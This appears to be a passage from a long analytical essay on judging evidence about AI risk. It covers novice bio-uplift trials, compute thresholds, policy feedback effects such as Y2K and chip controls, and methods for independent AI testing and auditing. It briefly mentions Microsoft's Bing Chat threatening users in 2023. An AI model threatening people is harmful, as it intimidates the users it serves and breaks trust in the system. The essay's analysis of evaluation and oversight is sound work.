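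Only 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group tended to get further through the individual steps. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The lack of a significant effect doesn't show that AI had no effect, just as failing to rule out a danger doesn't show that the danger exists.

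The effect was much larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices answered about 5 percent of difficult biology questions and tasks correctly with the internet alone and more than 17 percent with AI. Some of the questions came from SecureBio's tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. It cites both studies, so its conclusion isn't independent evidence.

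The laboratory trial also tested models that are now out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI and found that it had often given them wrong advice. Newer models gave more accurate advice. Both wrong advice and a lack of practical skill therefore held the novices back, and repeating the trial with current models might produce a different result.

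There is still little newer evidence from studies with people. In November 2026, Reflection tested whether its model Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than Kimi K3, which was already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the trial as small and its result as not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. The trial also answers a narrower question than the other two studies. If both models helped novices a great deal, the trial would show no difference, because Beam would add little danger of its own.

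Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026). The case is worrying for other reasons, but it involves trained scientists, so it provides almost no evidence about novices. The block is also another company action, and its value as evidence depends on what Anthropic saw in those scientists' conversations.

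The studies are better evidence about uplift than either company's label. Together, they suggest that mid-2025 models helped novices a lot with questions and planning but not very much with laboratory work, though a moderate benefit there remains possible.

### A legal label based on computing power

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The law then classes the model as posing "systemic risk" and requires its developer to assess and reduce the dangers. The developer may argue that its model is an exception.

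When the EU classifies a model as a systemic risk, officials may not have tested it, though the classification can sound like the result of an investigation. A developer can tell that its model has crossed the computing threshold by adding up the calculations used to train it. The resulting presumption is useful evidence that the model is large, and large models tend to be more capable. It adds no evidence for someone who already knows how much computing power went into the model (a likelihood ratio of 1).

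A label based on the amount of computation used in training is a very limited guide to a model's biological weapons risk. Removing dangerous virology from the training data hardly changes the number of calculations, so the label stays the same. A specialised protein-design program can fall well below the threshold and still be open to misuse. Bengio and colleagues cite one study that found high potential for misuse in 23 percent of the best biological AI tools, and another that found safeguards of any kind in only 3 percent of 375 such tools.

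The number of models above the threshold can also rise without regulators learning anything new. Bommasani and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer whose largest model took 10²⁴ calculations to train would cross the European threshold about 20 months later. They also note that it now takes less computing power to reach a given level of performance, so a new model below the threshold may be more capable than an old one above it.

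None of this makes the threshold a bad rule, because lawmakers need a criterion that developers can check in advance and that doesn't depend on disputed tests. Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds imperfect but necessary, and recommend ways to update them. A speed limit is useful for the same reasons, even though a driver who breaks it hasn't necessarily endangered anyone.

### Whether to wait for evidence

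*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments that demand strong evidence before they regulate can prevent that evidence from appearing. AI companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Researchers also have little data on harms that are hard to measure or have never happened, even if those harms would be serious. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies tried to delay regulation for years by calling for more research. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, and they propose 15 aims for such rules.

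Several people want more evidence before AI is regulated further. Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress, and some of her colleagues opposed SB 1047 partly because they saw "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models. The investor Martin Casado wants to keep existing rules until people understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. In an article, Bommasani and 16 co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policies, which is a weaker demand than waiting for someone to be hurt.

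The critics make a serious argument that a lack of evidence can't be enough to justify a rule, because people can imagine far more dangers than governments could ever regulate. A bad rule may also be hard to repeal and may keep out small competitors. Casper and colleagues reply that some of these critics have an interest in delay, and that five of the earlier article's 17 authors had company ties that it didn't disclose. These interests are a reason to check the article's factual claims more carefully, but they don't affect whether its argument about costly policies is sound.

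Much of the disagreement is about what a rule costs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a biological attack would cause $100 billion of damage. A reporting rule that costs $10 million and would prevent 1 percent of that damage is worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above 1 percent. A licensing system that costs $2 billion and would prevent 10 percent of the damage is worthwhile only if the probability is above 20 percent. Someone who puts the probability at 5 percent should support the first and oppose the second. Casper and colleagues would add that the reporting rule would also help everyone estimate the probability more accurately.

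This may be why the two sides' recommendations overlap. Bommasani later became a lead writer of the California report, which supports transparency rules, outside testing and incident reporting. The remaining dispute is mostly about costly rules and how long it is safe to wait. Hong and colleagues published their trial results in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4. Someone who helped run the trial argues in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that rigorous trials don't fit AI companies' release schedules, so companies should develop safeguards before a trial finds an urgent need for them. METR (2026), which tests AI models, published the same essay, so the two postings aren't endorsements from separate studies.

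A supporter of SB 53 can argue for the law without citing its passage as proof of danger. She can point to the rising test scores, the wide interval in the laboratory trial and the low cost of publishing a safety plan. An opponent can answer that the trial found no significant effect, that paperwork wouldn't stop a determined attacker, and that the money would be better spent on detecting outbreaks. New test results could change either person's mind, but neither should be swayed by the fact that the governor signed the bill.

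Opponents can make the same mistake in reverse by citing Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047 as evidence that the danger was imaginary. By the same reasoning, his signing of SB 53 a year later would show that AI had become dangerous in between. A simpler explanation is that the two bills had different requirements.

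## When a response changes what can be observed

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 showed little about whether AI was dangerous. A year without a disaster would be better evidence if nobody had acted to prevent one. But if a company has kept its riskiest model from the public all year, that restriction may be why there was no disaster.

In causal feedback, a policy response changes the facts that people later use to judge it. The response can hide a real danger or help bring about what people feared. People also misread the absence of a response, for instance when they take a company's inaction as proof that its warnings were false.

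### What a quiet year shows

Suppose a reader thinks a new model is as likely to be dangerous as harmless. A dangerous model has a 60 percent chance of causing visible harm within a year if anyone can use it, and a 5 percent chance if only approved customers can. A harmless model never causes any. After a quiet year without restrictions, her odds that the model is dangerous fall from 1 to 1 to 0.4 to 1, a probability of about 29 percent. After a quiet year with restrictions, they fall only to 0.95 to 1, or about 49 percent. If the yearly chance of harm stays the same, it takes about 18 quiet years with restrictions to reassure her as much as one quiet year without them.

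A critic who calls the restriction needless because the year was quiet is therefore treating the second case as if it were the first. But an official who claims that the restriction prevented a disaster is also probably wrong. Out of 100 such years, about 97 or 98 would be quiet, and the restriction would have prevented harm in only 27 or 28 of those, so the official's claim is about 28 percent likely to be true.

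Preventive measures often produce evidence that is more useful than the absence of incidents. When engineers repair a software flaw, as Anthropic's partners did in Project Glasswing, testers can attack an unrepaired copy to see how much damage an attacker could have done. A company that filters dangerous questions can count how many it blocked, although some will have come from curious students.

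### The repairs of 1999

Many older programs stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent as much as $500 billion checking and replacing systems before 1 January 2000, and very little broke. In the first hour of the new year, the worst failure reported in Australia and New Zealand was a bus ticket machine with the wrong date. People still disagree about how much harm the work prevented.

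In *The Y2K scare*, the economist Quiggin (2004) argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted, because places that had done little to prepare had no serious trouble. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and Eastern European countries and many small businesses ignored the problem almost entirely. Quiggin adds that the consultancy Gartner, which had done much to spread the concern, expected 35 percent of failures to occur during 1999, as financial systems began to handle dates in 2000. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system that year, so he thinks organisations could have stopped early and fixed most remaining faults as they appeared. Many organisations had already made repairs by then, which weakens this second argument, but some of those that came through 1999 safely were poorly prepared.

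Defenders of the repairs replied that these weren't fair comparisons. Developing countries, Russia and Eastern Europe depended less on computers and were more used to coping without them, according to The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000). The governments of Italy and Spain were less active in public, but large companies there had taken the problem seriously. Quiggin recalls in *Y2K*, an essay for the 25th anniversary, that some defenders also suggested a kind of herd immunity, in which repairs by large organisations protected those that did nothing.

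The American council that coordinated the repairs offered evidence for both sides. In surveys before 2000, more than 70 percent of companies said they had already had year-2000 faults, though the public had noticed almost none of them. The bug was common, but companies could usually fix it before it harmed anyone.

Programmers who replied to Quiggin's anniversary essay gave similarly mixed accounts. One had found faults that would have affected a company running medical tests for millions of patients in Queensland. Another had filled in a compliance report for a calculator program that never used the date. Quiggin accepts that the work was important in large organisations that relied on correct dates. He had publicly predicted that little would go wrong, so he has a reputation to protect, as do the people who did the repairs.

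The untreated cases are most convincing for small businesses, because prepared and unprepared ones operated in the same countries. Most small businesses probably gained little from special repairs. Large banks and hospitals are harder to judge, since no comparable group left its systems alone. A good study of the faults that programmers found could have narrowed the dispute, but Quiggin found no serious evaluation afterwards. Australia's programme cost an estimated A$12 billion, and the official report on it was 17 pages long.

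### Companies that warn and keep building

On 5 December 2026 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci published "The Fake A.I. Freakout We Fall for Every Time" in the New York Times. She argues that if Anthropic and OpenAI were really so worried, they could slow frontier development themselves, because they lead it. Parekh (2026) summarises her essay in the newsletter *AI* and largely agrees with it.

A small company can say that its restraint would change nothing, but the makers of the best models largely set the pace and could delay training the next one without a law. Instead, they ask for rules that Tufekci thinks would mostly hold back their competitors. She also notes that Anthropic could have ended the RSA rumour with one post, but it stayed silent until its paper came out that evening, while its share price rose. She doesn't claim to have proof that the companies plan these panics. Her argument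 requires only that they profit from them and decline to take the step that would show they were sincere.

Other critics had noticed the same gap between what AI companies say and what they do. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, compares the companies' warnings to Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was very concerned, but not enough to delay taking the company public.

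The companies mainly cite competition in reply. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) adds that if careful companies didn't build the technology, authoritarian governments might control it.

The action threshold shows when this reply works. Suppose a long pause would cost a company $20 billion and the disaster would cost $1 trillion. If pausing would remove the whole danger, the company should pause if it puts the probability of disaster above 2 percent. If rivals would carry on and the pause would remove only 4 percent of the danger, the threshold rises to 50 percent. A company that puts the probability at 20 percent would then keep building and ask for a law that slows everyone. But a company that doesn't believe its own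 warnings and wants to hinder its rivals would do the same, so this behaviour hardly helps an observer tell the two apart.

In effect, Tufekci's point about the frontier is that a leader's pause would remove much more than 4 percent. If it removed 20 percent, the threshold would be 10 percent, and the worried company in the example ought to stop. So the disagreement is largely about how quickly others would catch up. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, competition is a good reason for a company not to stop alone for years, but a much weaker reason not to slow down for a few weeks.

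A company's failure to pause is weak evidence about what it believes. Suppose 10 of every 100 sincerely worried companies would pause on their own for a year, and 1 of every 100 companies only pretending to worry would do the same. If the probability that a company is sincere starts at 50 percent, failing to pause lowers it to 48 percent (a likelihood ratio of 90/99), while pausing would raise it to 91 percent.

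An observer can learn more from choices that competition doesn't explain. A company that says it wants a law to slow everyone loses no ground to its rivals by supporting one, so paying lobbyists to fight that law would be strong evidence of insincerity. A New York legislator quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) said that technology companies have a long history of doing this. Postponing a share sale is a less clear test, because the money raised helps a company buy computing power and keep up with its rivals.

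Anthropic may have stayed silent about RSA to avoid revealing other research. On the day Tufekci's essay appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found real weaknesses in other encryption. If Anthropic already knew of them when the rumour spread, denying only the RSA claim could have helped outsiders work out what it had found. This doesn't show why Anthropic stayed silent, but it makes the silence weaker evidence that it wanted to profit.

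Whether a company believes its warnings is also a separate question from whether they are true. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) thinks the insiders are sincere but sees no reason to believe them. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) points to evidence for the warnings that doesn't depend on how companies behave. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Their opinions may share sources and may be wrong, but OpenAI's release schedule doesn't affect whether they are right.

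### Anthropic's six-week delay

In September 2026, TechRadar complained in *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* that no company had named an upcoming model that it would release later out of caution. Anthropic partly answered this complaint on 30 November, when Amodei disclosed a training delay in an essay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

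*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for such a close race and said no incident had prompted it.

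In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect can be this small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the later run can start from better methods.

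Amodei announced a second measure, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to help improve future ones, and proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for all companies. Parekh compares the six-week delay with that proposed minimum, but the minimum corresponds to the 14-day wait instead.

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay, once | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
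| 14-day wait, applied throughout a period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks for AI that fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, applied from January 2027 to every model improvement | About 2 months; 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland stresses that the estimates for the waiting periods are very uncertain, and all of them depend on his group's own model of AI progress. The group wants companies to stop AI research as soon as possible, so it has no obvious motive to make Anthropic's steps look generous, but it still called the 14-day wait "non-negligible".

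The pretraining delay disproves the claim that the leading companies never slow down. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic is sincere, because a company that only wanted to look careful could also accept a delay of a few days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, according to an earlier post by Parekh. That suggests investors didn't see the plan as very costly, but the RSA rumour was spreading the same morning, and nobody can tell which news moved the price.

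The delay adds almost nothing to the evidence that AI is dangerous. Amodei says it followed from a higher standard, not from anything Anthropic had found in a model. A small delay doesn't show that AI is safe either. Tufekci and Lifland both think the companies have done too little, but Tufekci takes this as a sign that they aren't really worried, while Lifland thinks the danger calls for many years of slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Its decision to continue is therefore some evidence that it thinks safe AI is possible, but it could think this and still consider the danger large.

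### Governments that do nothing

The same test applies to governments. A missing law is evidence of safety only if lawmakers would probably have passed one in response to a real danger. Suppose a legislature acts within two years in 30 of 100 cases where a danger is real and in 20 of 100 where it isn't. If it doesn't act in that time, the likelihood ratio is 70/80, which lowers the probability that the danger is real from 50 percent to about 47 percent.

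Like companies, governments may be worried about AI but unwilling to act alone, because restricting their own developers could just hand the lead to another country. They may also distrust the people asking for rules. Vice President JD Vance's remark that AI companies are "begging the government to regulate them" fits either explanation, as well as a belief that the danger is small.

Government effort has been a poor measure of danger. Quiggin observes that governments did not act vigorously on climate change despite decades of research, yet spent heavily on the year-2000 problem with almost no peer-reviewed research on how serious it was. One likely reason is that the year-2000 problem had a fixed date, after which it would be clear who was to blame.

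Inaction is more informative when officials had good private information and an easy way to act. If a government agency had tested a model, found that it could break into defended networks, and could have warned businesses with a single email, its silence would be hard to explain. We can learn very little from the inaction of a parliament that has never debated the matter.

### Predictions that change their own results

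The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and applied it only to beliefs that start out false, such as depositors' fear that a sound bank will fail. He warned that once such a belief comes true, whoever predicted the outcome will cite events as proof that they were right from the start.

Merton also showed how to test for a self-fulfilling prophecy. White trade unionists in the United States had kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Some Black workers did take strikers' jobs because they were shut out of union jobs. Merton pointed out that strikebreaking by Black workers almost disappeared in industries where the unions later admitted them, which suggests that the exclusion had caused the behaviour that unionists used to justify it.

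The machine-learning paper *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the same problem mathematically. In one example, a bank predicts that a borrower will default, so it charges her more interest, which makes default more likely. The paper uses θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data the world produces once people use that model. Standard methods assume that the data stay the same whichever model people use, but here changing θ also changes the data. A model is "performatively stable" if its settings θ are the best fit to D(θ), the data its own use produces.

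In an invented example, companies would suffer 100 successful cyberattacks a month if nobody published a forecast. An agency publishes a forecast, and companies take enough care to prevent one attack for every two it predicts.

attacks = 100 − 0.5 × forecast

The agency first predicts 100 attacks, and 50 happen. It predicts 50 for the next month, companies relax, and 75 happen. If it keeps using the last result as its next forecast, the number of attacks goes to about 63, then 69, and settles near 67. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable point like this if changes in the model don't change the data too much and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. If each predicted attack led companies to prevent more than one, the agency's forecasts would swing more and more widely until they reached a practical limit.

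Once the forecast settles at 67, the agency will be right every month, and people may wrongly conclude that it has measured the danger. Without a forecast, there would be 100 attacks. The agency first predicted that number, and it looked like an embarrassing exaggeration. A forecast's accuracy therefore can't show how dangerous the world would be if people ignored it.

### Export controls and Chinese chips

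In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Less than a year later, Huawei launched a phone with an advanced processor made in China by the chipmaker SMIC. Some observers took the phone as proof that the controls had driven China to make its own chips. Others thought the controls themselves proved that China had been a serious threat all along.

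The controls showed that American officials thought advanced chips were important for military AI and that China would struggle to replace them. The officials may have had intelligence to support this, but anyone could also have read that the best models needed thousands of such chips. Better evidence came in 2024, when Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

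The effects of the controls are harder to establish. They gave Chinese companies that had been buying from the American firm Nvidia a strong reason to support a domestic supplier, which probably helped Huawei. But China had created a national chip fund in 2014 and set targets for self-sufficiency in 2015. In July 2022, before the October controls, the analysis firm TechInsights reported that SMIC was already making chips with a 7-nanometre process, the same general class of process it later used for Huawei's phone.

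State spending shows a similar pattern. China's first chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan. The second raised about 204 billion in 2019, and the third raised 344 billion in 2024. If the increase from the second fund to the third had been proportional to the previous one, the third would have raised about 300 billion. On this crude comparison, most of the third fund would have existed without the 2022 controls. But the second fund isn't a clean baseline, because the United States had already restricted sales to the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei by then.

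This case only partly fits Merton's definition, because the belief that China wanted independence from American chips was true from the beginning. But the controls may have made that wish stronger and more urgent, so an official who cites China's later efforts as proof of its original intentions may be counting some effects of the policy as reasons for it.

The delay between a restriction and its effects also misleads people. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on Nvidia chips that were designed to comply with the 2022 rules and that the United States did not restrict until October 2023. V3's success therefore showed little about Chinese-made chips, or about how well developers could manage once the tighter rules took full effect. A gap of 6 to 12 months between American and Chinese models also can't show whether the controls work, because without them the gap might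 have been smaller, since Chinese developers would have had more chips, or larger, since China would have put less effort into replacing foreign chips.

### Looking for what would have happened anyway

In each of these cases, an observer needs to ask what people would have seen without the response, then look for a comparison group, a delay or an untreated case that shows it.

| Case | What people would probably have seen without the response | Where to look |
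|---|---|---|
| A restricted model and a quiet year | Harm, if the model is dangerous | A model of similar ability that anyone can use |
| Year-2000 repairs | More failures, mainly in systems that depended on dates | Small businesses that made no repairs; no good match for large banks |
| A company that warns but doesn't pause | No response to remove; the question is what a sincere company would have done | Its lobbying, and what it does if rivals agree to slow down |
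| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining in November | Rivals that didn't delay, allowing for their different starting points |
| Chip controls | Continued purchases from Nvidia and a growing state chip programme | Chinese chipmaking before each new rule; industries that could still buy foreign technology |

Solar panels and batteries are useful comparisons for the last row. China came to dominate both without the United States first cutting off its supplies, so Chinese industry doesn't need an embargo to advance quickly. But advanced chips are much harder to make, so progress in solar panels can't show how fast chipmaking would have advanced.

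Untreated groups are rarely a random sample. Organisations that ignore a security warning are often small and may not interest attackers, so their escaping attack doesn't prove that a large bank could have safely ignored the warning too. Delays can give a fairer comparison if they are unrelated to the danger. If a shortage of engineers means that half the hospitals in a region, chosen by lot, get a security fix in March and the rest get it in June, comparing attacks on the two groups in April and May will give a fair estimate of how much the fix prevented.

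## Practices that keep evidence independent

Independent evidence needs planning, just as a fair comparison like the one between the hospitals has to be arranged before the attacks begin. Once a tester has read the developer's results, or a regulator has published a warning without giving its basis, it is hard to tell what either would have concluded alone. The people who test AI models, act on the tests and report on both can prevent much of this problem, mostly with modest effort.

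### Deciding in advance what counts as a result

Testers should write down the question and the pass mark before they see any results. Suppose a test raises the alarm for 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 8. The testers could score the model's attempts in five ways, for instance by counting partial successes or ignoring runs that crashed. If they try all five and report whichever looks most alarming, a harmless model will set off at least one alarm 41 percent of the time, assuming the five methods' errors are unrelated. The ratio falls to about 2.4. A company that wants to clear its model can instead report the least alarming result, and at least one of the five methods would clear a dangerous model 67 percent of the time.

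Psychologists increasingly register their plans before an experiment. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) committed to recruiting between 200 and 400 people and stopping once the evidence for or against each hypothesis exceeded 5 to 1. They later disclosed that they could have stopped at 250 participants but noticed this only after 319 had taken part. Readers can see that the slip was harmless because they know the plan.

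This practice gives testers somewhat less flexibility. If they think of a better method halfway through, they can still use it, but they have to label it as a later addition. The practice fails mainly when someone sets a threshold that every current model is sure to pass, or words it so loosely that any result will fit.

### Recording a judgement before hearing anyone else's

After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, FBI fingerprint examiners wrongly concluded with "100 percent certainty" that a print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), from CSAFE, a publicly funded forensic research centre, recounts the error. *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners’ markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) reports that the first examiner marked seven features of the print before comparing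 it with Mayfield's, then reinterpreted five of them to fit. Mayfield's print had influenced what the examiners saw in the other one, and they then treated the resemblance as evidence against him.

Linear sequential unmasking is meant to prevent this. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, set out the procedure roughly as follows.

1. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone, records its features and notes how sure she is of each.
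2. Only then does she see the suspect's print.
3. She may revise her first analysis, but she documents every change. If she wants to change something she had been sure of, a second examiner who doesn't know her conclusion may have to review it.

An expanded version also controls the order in which examiners see other information. They start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant, as *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains. On the CSAFE worksheet, they rate each item from 1 to 5 on those three criteria.

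An AI laboratory could do much the same. Someone who grades Heron's attempts to break into a network would read the logs with the model's name removed, mixed with logs from older models. She would record whether each attack succeeded and how confident she was before a colleague who does no grading told her what the developer had found and which governments had acted.

If an analyst knew the other evidence beforehand, her report would partly repeat it. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) gives the example of a DNA analyst who knows that an eyewitness has identified the suspect. The jury hears the identification twice, once from the eyewitness and again indirectly through the analyst. In April 2024 an Oregon court barred prosecutors from telling a jury that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's work, because the second had known the first one's conclusion. This knowledge can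 greatly weaken the evidence. A tester who knows that an earlier test was positive, and reports half her negative results as positive, is like the agencies that gave in to the crowd half the time, whose likelihood ratio fell from 4 to 1.5.

Experiments suggest that outside information can bias how examiners judge evidence. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17 percent of their own past judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Ulery and colleagues gave 170 examiners 22 pairs of prints each, and the software required them to mark the crime-scene print before seeing the other one. When examiners declared a match, they had added or deleted features 90.3 percent of the time. Most of these changes were probably harmless, since only one of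 the matches was wrong and a second look can reveal real detail. But in the one false match, the examiner made extreme changes, adding almost all the matching features after seeing the other print.

There is much less evidence that unmasking solves the problem. Oberlader and Verschuere asked 308 people, few of them with any experience, to score a fictional offender on a standard scale for predicting new crimes. Participants then learned the correct score and decided how closely to follow it. Irrelevant details about the case drew them away from the correct score just as much when the details came after the scoring as before it. Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024) tested fingerprint experts and students in *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material* and found that withholding case information had no effect.

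Supporters of unmasking objected that the method would remove irrelevant details altogether, not just delay them, and that real assessors never learn the correct score. Oberlader and Verschuere answered in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025) that psychologists who assess offenders have little guidance on what is irrelevant, so they can't easily keep it out. They still call the method promising and want trials with experts. Both sides have a point, but AI testing is closer to fingerprint analysis than to psychological assessment, because a grader reading an attack log doesn't need to know what a finance minister thinks.

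Unmasking helps prevent evidence loops even if it doesn't cure anyone's bias, because the tester writes down her first judgement before she learns what others concluded. If her final judgement moves towards theirs, readers can still use the first as separate evidence. Testers should therefore publish both.

Some forensic scientists object that context makes examiners more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by Bill Thompson, whose model of forensic decisions shows that irrelevant information can lower an examiner's threshold for declaring a match and so markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. But the objection may sometimes be right, since a tester who knows that two other laboratories succeeded may well reach the correct answer more often. Her opinion is then a better guide for someone who reads only her report, but someone who has already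 read the other two would learn more from a tester who didn't know their results.

The method takes time and needs an extra person to control the information. Perhaps for that reason, very few forensic laboratories have adopted serious measures against bias, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Costa Rica* (2025), which describes a pilot of unmasking in one laboratory's documents section. When the method fails, the usual cause is a leak. Dror reports that fingerprint examiners receive information about a suspect's criminal history more than 40 percent of the time. Information can leak in AI testing too, because testers read the news and a grader may recognise a famous model from its writing style even when its name is hidden.

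### Collecting forecasts before the discussion

Officials ask experts about claims that nobody can test yet, such as what AI models will do in three years. In an ordinary meeting, the first confident speaker can influence everyone else. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, avoids this. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons. An organiser circulates the answers and reasons without names, the experts revise their answers, and the process repeats once or twice. The organiser should publish the first-round answers, because they are the only ones the experts gave before seeing each other's.

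Experts need to be kept apart only until each has answered once, which also deals with the complaint that isolating them wastes what they could learn from each other. In *Analysis of noise and bias errors in intelligence information systems*, feedback from the group made analysts' scores for threats more consistent and closer to the correct ones. The correct scores relied on the expert who had designed the scenario, so part of the improvement may have been analysts adopting that expert's way of thinking.

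The organiser should also ask experts how much they don't know, because, as Lohn points out, a single probability doesn't show this. An expert who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 25 percent might be 25 percent certain that it will happen and 75 percent certain that it won't. She might instead be 0.1 percent certain that it will and 0.3 percent certain that it won't, which means she has almost no evidence. An official should treat these two answers very differently.

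The main weakness of a Delphi exercise is that experts who answer separately may all have read the same report. The organiser should ask each expert to name the two or three pieces of evidence that mattered most to her forecast, to see how many original sources the panel has. Even when the sources are independent, agreement in the last round is weak evidence because the method encourages experts to agree.

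### Varying the tests and declaring ties

By the earlier formula, five laboratories whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as only about 1.7 independent ones. Using different tasks, staff and routes of access might reduce the correlation to 0.2, raising that number to 2.8, but it also makes the laboratories' results harder to compare. When two varied tests disagree, it may be unclear which difference was responsible, so it helps to keep a few tasks in common.

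Testers should also disclose specifically what they needed from the developer. Disclosures usually fail by being so general that they fit every study. A more useful one would read: "The developer gave us two weeks of free access to a version released in March. It paid us nothing. It could ask us to remove security details, and asked for one deletion." Readers learn much less from the word "independent". Casper and colleagues cite research showing that a large majority of computer science academics have worked for large technology companies or received money from them. Such ties don't make a result wrong, but two laboratories that rely on the same developer's goodwill may both hesitate to publish the same kind of bad news.

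### What outside auditors can see

The California report of June 2025 recommended outside testing of advanced models, and by September 2026 state and federal legislators, the executive branch and AI companies had all proposed plans, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). OpenAI endorsed a measure that would require audits, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

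*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed plan. It proposes that auditors check companies' safety claims using confidential information, including staff interviews and records of how the company trained its models. It defines four levels of assurance. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but could rule out significant deception by the company at the highest. The paper recommends level 1, which matches the best current practice, as a minimum for all advanced developers, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

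An auditor who rereads the company's test logs may catch a mistake in them, but her conclusion and the company's still come from the same source and should be counted as one piece of evidence. If she runs her own test, the result counts separately. An audit report should therefore mark which findings rest on the company's data and which on the auditor's own work.

Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessments use only public information and products. When developers allow more access, they usually do so through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A developer that can block publication can allow only the favourable audits to appear, which misleads readers in the same way as choosing a scoring method after seeing the results. Even good access can go out of date, as it did for the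 outside testers who had only the early version of Mythos Preview.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported a December 2026 White House announcement that AI companies would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reported that the Assure Act would require such auditors and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. Appointing an auditor is a policy response and isn't evidence of what a model can do, though the auditor's findings might be if she is free to publish them.

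Auditors have a conflict of interest when the companies they audit pay them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a friendly firm, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One option is to adapt an idea RAND has studied for the courts, which is to hide from expert witnesses whether the prosecution or the defence hired them. Similarly, people could be paid from a common fund to grade test logs without knowing whose model produced them.

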